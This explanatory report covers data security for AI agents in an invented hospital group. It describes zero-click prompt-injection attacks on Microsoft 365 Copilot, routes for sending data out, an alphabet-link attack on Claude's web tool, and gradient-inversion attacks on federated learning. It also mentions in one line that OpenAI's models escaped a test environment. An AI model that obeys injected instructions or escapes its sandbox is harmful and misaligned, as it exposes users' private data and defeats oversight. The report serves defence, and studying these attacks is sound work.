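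The employee doesn't have to click on anything, or even open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. In the discoverers' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) warns that other retrieval assistants and agents may have the same weakness.

Copilot still had this weakness eighteen months later. On 3 December 2026, the same team, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more routes for sending data out in Simonovich (2026), *ReLeak*. Each starts with an email that Copilot reads during a normal request, and each got past Microsoft's injection detector. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how each route sent data out and when Microsoft closed it.

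| How the data left | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copilot put it in an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched | 15 November |
| Copilot created an Office or PDF file containing an address, which Microsoft's background software then opened | 11 November |
| Copilot ran code that got around the network restrictions on its sandbox | 17 September |

Cato knew of no customers who had lost data, so the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is misleading. The article describes a "campaign" to steal data from victims. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in complaining that Microsoft has made too little progress, but the record gives the complaint some support. Another 2026 attack, SearchLeak, also used Bing to get data past Copilot's block on unknown sites, though its victim had to click a link, according to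 SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Microsoft can block each route as researchers find it, but any new feature that fetches a web address may open another.

### Permissions, links and clicks

Inherited permissions limit how much an injected agent can take, but they don't stop the theft. In EchoLeak, Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Inherited permissions also work badly when they come from the wrong person. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from the vendor Nudge Security showing that agents often run on the credentials of whoever built them. An agent may keep that access after its creator changes jobs, and the logs show the creator's name instead of the agent's. The hospital should give each agent its own account and limit its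 access for each task to the record of the patient concerned.

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove, because the assistant stays useful without it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules instead of a second model that an attacker could fool. OpenAI's security chief said the mode removes some functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

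A milder option is to restrict which addresses an agent may open. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page the tool had already opened linked to it. Willison describes how a researcher exploited the last rule by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and getting Claude to spell out its user's name, home city and employer by opening those links. Each visit reveals one letter, so a ten-letter surname takes ten visits. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links it finds on pages it has opened.

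Lists of approved sites fail if an attacker can collect data from one of them. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers were able to register. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could reach Anthropic's own API, and researchers showed that injected instructions could make it upload files to an attacker's account there. Data can also leave through an internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how Check Point Research used a software store shared by supposedly isolated ChatGPT workspaces to pass instructions to one account and send its Gmail data to another. OpenAI has closed that route.

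Asking the user to approve each action gives limited protection. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that occasionally asked for permission. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Software can also forge approval. Constantin reports in *AI agent security* (2026) that another browser extension could imitate a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read Gmail, documents and calendars, because Claude's extension did not check whether the click was real. Confirmation is more useful when it is reserved for rare actions and shows the user exactly what data will be sent and to whom.

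### What detectors can promise

Anthropic's coding agent has an alternative to constant approval called auto mode, in which software decides which actions to block. By Anthropic's count, auto mode would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack three Claude models running in auto mode, using 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded.

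That is a much better result than Microsoft's detector achieved against Cato, but some attacks could still succeed. If the attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence. But the attempts drew on only 72 scenarios, and if repeating a scenario adds no information, the upper limit rises to about 4%. Real attackers can also invent scenarios unlike any of these. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suspects that an ordinary-looking instruction to install a malicious software package might still work.

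As with extraction, attackers can try many times. If a detector has a 99% chance of stopping each injected email, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A detector is still worth having as an extra layer, provided the hospital also measures how many legitimate requests it blocks, because a system that refused every request would also have stopped all 720 attacks.

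### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

CaMeL, a design from 2025, doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It uses two language models and an ordinary program, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text and extracts whatever the program asks for, such as a date. It has no tools.
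3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy and blocks any call that would send data somewhere it isn't allowed to go.

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's agent to send test results to the family doctor named in a referral email. The results come from the patient's record, while the address comes from outside. The hospital's policy might allow patient data to go only to addresses in its own directory of doctors. If an attacker has planted a different address in the email, the interpreter blocks the message, however convincing the planted text is.

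Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and banking, in which some of the data contains injected instructions. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. Its designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this drop as modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. It also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

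The drawbacks could be greater in a hospital, depending on the work. CaMeL fixes its plan before the agent reads anything from outside, so it suits tasks like "file this referral" but not "follow the instructions in this email". Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that is too strict will block legitimate work. Malicious text can still make the quarantined model produce a false summary, which CaMeL would then send to the correct recipient.

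### Which tasks the hospital's agent can keep

In the invented example, the group plans to sell an agent that reads incoming email, patient records and the web. It would meet all three conditions. The table shows what happens to six of its tasks when the group removes each condition in turn.

| Task | No patient records | No outside text | No way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a discharge letter | Fails | Works | Works |
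| Sort new email by department | Works | Fails | Works |
| Compare a referral email with the patient's history | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Look up a drug warning on the web | Works, without patient details | Fails | Works only from a stored copy |
| Send appointment reminders | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Answer a patient's email about her results | Fails | Fails | Works as a draft that a doctor sends |

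Blocking the agent from sending data out leaves it able to do the most tasks, but the group has to block every route. The agent's answers should appear as plain text, without images or live links. No background software should open addresses in files the agent creates, and any code the agent runs should have no network connection. The group should test that the code can't reach the network, since OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in the Hugging Face breach.

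The other two conditions are harder to remove than they appear in the table. An inbox is full of private data, so even an email-sorting agent without access to records should process each message separately and keep nothing from earlier ones. Patient records also contain outside text, such as referral letters and messages from patients. The "no outside text" column would be accurate only if the agent read nothing but notes written by hospital staff, and even those may include paragraphs pasted from elsewhere.

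The group could therefore sell several narrow agents instead of one broad one. One would search the web without access to records, and another would read email and records without being able to send anything. Anything the web agent passes to the records agent still counts as outside text. Appointment reminders don't need a language model, because an ordinary program can fill in the date and the patient's name.

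Answering a patient's email needs all three conditions, and a busy doctor may approve drafts without reading them. The group can make this task much safer by letting the agent open only that patient's record and having ordinary software take the reply address from the record instead of the email. A successful injection could still put false information in the reply, which the doctor would need to catch, but it could send out only that patient's medical data, and only to the patient's own address.

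## Letting others compute on data without giving them a copy

Suppose two neighbouring hospital groups in the invented example also hold a million clinical notes each. All three groups would get a better model by training on the combined three million notes, but they compete for patients, and none wants to give the others a copy. They want their notes to be "available but not visible", a phrase from Chinese policy. NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), a plan from China's economic planning agency and two other government bodies, lists several techniques for this. The techniques differ in what leaves each hospital and whom the hospital has to trust.

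| Method | What leaves each hospital | Whom it must trust | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Changes to the model's weights | The coordinator and, to some extent, the partners | Notes rebuilt from the changes; memorized text | Network traffic; engineers at every site |
| Confidential computing | Encrypted notes, which one protected machine decrypts | The chip maker, the program, anyone who can open the server | Secrets read from memory traffic; memorized text | A few per cent of speed |
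| Secure multiparty computation | Random-looking fragments | Enough partners not to collude | Whatever the answer reveals | Very slow for language models |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted data that the server never decrypts | Whoever holds the key | Whatever the answer reveals | Very slow for language models |
| Supervised access room | Results that staff have checked | The staff and the visitors | Anything the staff miss | Staff time |
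| Data space with usage rules | Data or results, as the rules allow | The operator and the recipients | Anything a recipient can read | Shared standards and logging |

### Federated learning

In federated learning, the notes stay in each hospital and the model travels:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own notes.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which is the list of changes to the weights.
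4. The coordinator adds the average of the updates to the model and starts the next round.

In symbols, the new weights are

W_new = W + (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + ΔW₃) / 3

where W is the old weights and each ΔW is one hospital's update. If the hospitals train only 200 million added weights, an update takes up 0.4 GB. A hundred rounds would send 40 GB out of each hospital, more than thirteen times the size of its notes.

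A 2022 study in *Nature Communications* used federated learning to train a brain tumour detector on scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The detector outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons can target 33% better than a model trained on public scans. This result measures the benefit of training on more scans, but not how much the model updates sent from each site revealed about those scans.

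### Rebuilding records from updates

A hospital computes its update from its notes, so the update contains information about them. For a common type of layer, the gradient (the raw material of an update) is

gradient = Xᵀ × E

Each row of X is the vector for one token in the batch, and E is the error signal from later layers, so each column of the gradient is a weighted sum of token vectors. With a single token, every column would be a multiple of that token's vector, and the coordinator could find the token by trying every token in the vocabulary. A batch of 16 notes mixes thousands of vectors, and engineers have often relied on this mixing to hide individual notes.

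*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) showed that an attacker can often undo the mixing. The attack first keeps the tokens whose vectors fit the gradient, then assembles them into fluent candidate sentences. It then computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and picks the few candidates whose gradients best add up to the real one. The coordinator in this test follows the rules and only studies what it receives. The table shows how closely the rebuilt film reviews matched the originals for GPT-J 6B, with 100 as a perfect score.

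| Reviews in the batch | Earlier attack (DAGER) | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

The paper reports some of these figures under the names of two different measures of word overlap, so they are best read as approximate. The attack still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *SoK* that such attacks pose a limited threat to practical systems, partly because hospitals or phones train for many steps before sharing anything. Li and Li tested the effect of this extra training on GPT-2, a small model, and the overlap stayed above 90 even after 20 passes through the local data. This weakens the earlier conclusion for text, though the test used short film reviews, which are easier to rebuild than clinical notes.

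The three hospitals have some protection because they would share only added weights. SOMP uses the gradient of a full matrix in the model's first layer, which the hospitals would never send. DAGER can work on added weights, but only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank of the added matrices, a measure of their size that is usually between 1 and 64. A single 400-word note has about 530 tokens, so it would usually exceed that limit.

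A dishonest coordinator can recover more data. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) gave victims a doctored pre-trained model that makes each column of an added matrix expose the token at one chosen position. The number of exposed tokens can't exceed the rank times the number of layers the attack uses. With a rank of 16 and 11 usable layers, the limit is 176 tokens, or a third of a note. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes a different attack, in which a dishonest coordinator perfectly rebuilt batches of up to 4,096 images or table rows.

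According to *Hear No Evil* (2025), participants can detect such tampering by checking the statistics of the weights before training, so these attacks need not be a serious threat. The hospitals can check their base model more simply. It is public, so each hospital can download a copy from the original developer and compare hashes, which would expose MineGrad's doctored model. The added weights change every round, so the hospitals still need the statistical check for those.

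Many federated systems also use secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates. This hides each participant's data much better when the sum covers thousands of phones than when it covers three hospitals. If each hospital uses a batch of 16, the sum mixes 48 notes, well within the range of batch sizes from which Li and Li recovered text. Two hospitals that collude can also subtract their own updates from the sum to get the third hospital's exact update.

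Adding noise to the updates works better. In a small test on single reviews, Li and Li cut the overlap from 78 to about 10 by increasing the noise. They didn't clip the gradients or track a privacy budget, so the result has no formal privacy guarantee.

### Confidential computing and attestation

The hospitals could instead send their encrypted notes to a machine that is designed to keep even its operator from reading them. Its processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine with keys that the operator's software never has. Joint training would go as follows:

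1. The hospitals agree on a training program, and each computes its hash.
2. A cloud provider starts the program in the protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed proof of what code is running is called an attestation.
3. Each hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with its own. The graphics processors (GPUs) provide a similar signed report.
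4. Each hospital then sends the machine the key to its notes.
5. The program trains the model and releases only the weights.

For private inference, a doctor's software makes the same checks before it sends a prompt. The hospital group can also use this method to run its model on rented servers without revealing the weights to the cloud provider.

An attestation identifies the program, but the hospitals still have to read the code. A program that writes every prompt to an unencrypted log will leak the prompts even if its attestation is genuine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before that data reaches the GPU, and has full control over the GPU's configuration. A flaw in the hospitals' own software could therefore undo the hardware's protection.

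Confidential computing causes only a small slowdown when the software is well configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its speed, and training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13%. Badly configured software lost 30% to 40%. Almost all of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips, while calculations inside a GPU were unaffected. A $30,000 fine-tuning run might therefore cost $3,000 to $4,500 more. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, and they did not test its security.

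### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. The device costs less than $1,000 to build, according to The Hacker News (2025). *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attack is possible because the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. By recording the traffic, an attacker can see which values repeat and gradually work out secrets.

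In some cases those secrets included the keys used to sign attestations, taken from "fully updated machines in trusted status". Someone with such a key can sign a valid attestation for a machine that has no protection, and the researchers showed that this also defeats Nvidia's GPU protection. The hospitals would find the signature valid and send the decryption keys for their notes to an ordinary computer.

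The chip makers don't promise to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no fix. Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope. It lists its Xeon 6 processors among the affected products, and Asad and Grunseid ran their speed tests on one of these.

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack because somebody has to physically install the device. That helps against outsiders, but the hospitals chose this technology to hide their notes from the operator, whose staff can open the servers. A forged attestation can also come from a machine anywhere, so the hospitals should ask the cloud provider to confirm separately that the machine is one of its own.

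*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that needs no device and uses software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021. The processor derives its attestation keys from that secret, so the hospitals should refuse to use Milan machines. On newer hardware, confidential computing protects well against a hacker who has taken over the provider's software, but much less well against a provider determined to cheat.

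### Computing on encrypted data

Secure multiparty computation doesn't need special chips. Suppose the three hospitals, A, B and C, want to know how many of their patients had a rare reaction to a drug, without revealing their own figures of 4, 7 and 1. Each hospital splits its number into three random-looking fragments, keeps one and gives one to each of the other two. All sums use only the last two digits, so 104 counts as 4.

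| | Fragment for A | Fragment for B | Fragment for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 31 | 58 | 15 | 104, so 4 |
| B's number | 62 | 20 | 25 | 107, so 7 |
| C's number | 44 | 9 | 48 | 101, so 1 |
| Column total | 137, so 37 | 87 | 88 | 212, so 12 |

Each hospital announces only its column total, and the three totals add up to the right answer, 12. A single fragment reveals nothing about the number it came from.

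Addition is fast because each hospital does it alone. To multiply two hidden numbers, the hospitals have to exchange data, and a language model needs billions of multiplications per token. PUMA, a 2023 system, took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 600-token discharge letter would take 50 hours. A server that writes 20 tokens a second would finish it in 30 seconds, 6,000 times as fast.

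With homomorphic encryption, one server does all the computation on data it can't read. The doctor's computer encrypts the prompt, the server calculates with the encrypted numbers, and only the doctor's key can decrypt the answer. The common schemes handle only addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate the model's other functions. Each multiplication also adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and the server must run a slow refresh step before the noise makes the data unrecoverable. In 2024, a system called THOR took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, and the hospital group's model is more than 600 times that size.

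These timings are two and three years old, and newer systems are faster, so buyers should ask for current timings for a model of the size they plan to use. Both methods are already practical for small calculations, such as totals or simple risk scores.

### Access rooms and data spaces

In a supervised access room, analysts come to the data and staff check what they take away. OpenSAFELY, an English system, applies this idea to family doctors' records. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and the system runs it on the real records. A 2020 study in *Nature* used OpenSAFELY to examine 10,926 Covid-related deaths among 17 million adults, while the records stayed in the data centre of the company that already stored them.

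Staff at an access room can check a table of results for groups so small that they identify someone. If the room also releases trained models, it needs to test whether training data can be extracted from them, because nobody can check 70 billion weights by reading them.

A data space connects many organisations under shared rules. NDRC describes usage controls that turn a provider's conditions into machine-readable terms, such as who may use the data, when, where and how. Software can enforce these terms only while the data stays inside the system, not after a partner has downloaded it.

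China plans to build more than 100 "trusted data spaces" by 2028. Zheng's *China aims for more than 100 'trusted data spaces' by 2028* describes them as secure infrastructure that connects data owners, users and developers. Of the first 63 pilots, selected in 2025, 28 are run by companies, 22 are for whole industries and 13 are for cities, according to China Unicom (Hong Kong) Innovation Research Institute's *Grasping the Global Wave of Data Elements* (2026). The National Data Administration says the pilots had led to 457 datasets and 136 specialised AI models by late November 2026.

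A phone app for Shanghai's Hongqiao transport hub, which handles more than 1.1 million passengers a day, now combines live information on the metro, buses and taxi queues that used to be kept in separate systems. Shanghai's data space for transport and logistics has developed more slowly. The first 16 of its 30 planned data products went live in November 2025, according to the city transport commission's work plan, *上海市交通物流行业可信数据空间2026年工作要点* (2026).

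These results show that the organisations can connect their systems. They are weak evidence about whether the data stays secret, because taxi queue data is hardly confidential and a count of datasets doesn't show whether any leaked. Cross-border data spaces are at a much earlier stage.

*‘Trusted Data Spaces’*, a critical analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, notes that the Chinese government or an authorised third party oversees the spaces. It argues that the wider system gives Beijing access to foreign companies' sensitive information. Whether or not that is true, a data space can hide a hospital's notes from other members while leaving them readable by the operator, so a hospital should ask who holds the encryption keys before it joins.

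### What the answer reveals

Even if the computation is perfectly secret, its result can reveal private data. In the drug reaction example, the hospitals learned only that the total was 12. But if A and B share their own figures of 4 and 7 with each other, they can work out that C had one patient with the reaction. If C serves a small town, people there may be able to guess who it was. No encryption can prevent this, because A and B only need the correct total and their own figures.

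The same is true of a trained model. If the three hospitals trained a model on their notes under flawless encryption, it would have essentially the same weights and memorized passages as if they had pooled the notes openly. Joint training could even increase the risk to the woman with chest pain, because customers of all three groups could query a model trained on her note.

The hospitals therefore need to limit what the computation releases as well as hide what goes in. For counts, they can withhold those for very small groups and add noise to the rest. For a model, they can train it with differential privacy and test whether training data can be extracted from it before anyone outside uses it. They have to add the noise before the result leaves the protected computation, because a partner who sees the exact answer even once can keep it.

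### One privacy budget for three partners

Suppose the hospitals promise that everything they release from the three million notes will together satisfy differential privacy with ε = 3 for each patient. Under the pure definition, the budgets of separate releases add up:

ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … ≤ 3

With a total privacy budget of 3, an attacker who starts with a 1% belief that a patient is in the data can become at most about 17% confident. If each of the three hospitals assumed it had its own budget of 3, the total would be 9 and the limit would rise to 98.8%. The hospitals therefore have to track their combined use of a single budget.

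A common way to release a count under differential privacy is to add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε patients. The table shows how hospital A's use of the privacy budget affects the other two hospitals if they split the rest equally and each asks for one count.

| A spends | Left for B and C, each | Noise in each of their counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 patients |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.8 patients |
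| 2.8 | 0.1 | 14 patients |
| 3 | 0 | No answer allowed |

B can also use up its own share. If it divides a budget of 1 among 100 counts, each will have noise of about 141 patients, far too much to detect a reaction that affected 12.

The notes are still nonrival, because A's queries leave every note intact for B and C, but private access to them is rival, since each query reduces what the others can learn. Jones and Tonetti's case for sharing data widely depends on everyone being able to use it at once, and a strict privacy budget takes away part of that advantage. Allocating the budget first come, first served would favor whichever hospital asked fastest, so the partners should agree on shares or priorities beforehand.

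Once the hospitals have released an answer, any number of people can reuse it without drawing further on the privacy budget. If all three want the same count, they can ask once with the whole budget and get noise of about 0.5 patients. If they split the budget and ask separately, each gets noise of about 1.4 patients. They should therefore use the budget first on questions that all of them want answered.

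A query about A's patients uses none of the budget of people who have only ever been to B. With the small allowance δ, the total for many small queries also grows more slowly than their simple sum. But earlier losses still count if the hospitals reset the budget every January, so a patient whose notes stay in the data for three years will have a total of 9.

Training one language model could easily use up the whole privacy budget. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, private fine-tuning with ε = 8 had no measurable benefit on one set of topics, so a budget of ε = 3 may not be enough to teach a model much medicine. The hospitals might learn more from a few dozen well-chosen counts.

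### When a contract and an audit work better

Sometimes an engineer has to read the data, which none of the encrypted methods allows. If the joint model keeps writing the wrong dose, for example, someone needs to read the notes it was trained on. The hospitals could let two named engineers read 500 notes on a computer at the hospital that holds them, under a contract that bans copying, and have an auditor check the logs.

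A contract is also the better choice for data that does little harm if it leaks or that soon goes out of date, such as the number of free beds on each ward. Building a federated system for that would waste money that the hospitals could spend on protecting patient records. The partner should be a known organisation that can afford to pay damages, and the auditor needs the right to inspect its machines and backups. A contract with audits isn't enough when a competitor would hold a million complete notes, because an auditor can easily miss a hidden copy.

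The hospitals need a contract even if they use the technical methods, since encryption doesn't determine who may sell the joint model or who pays if it leaks. The contract also has to specify whether, if one hospital leaves, the other two must retrain the model without its notes. Those notes never left the hospital's own servers, but the joint model was trained on them.
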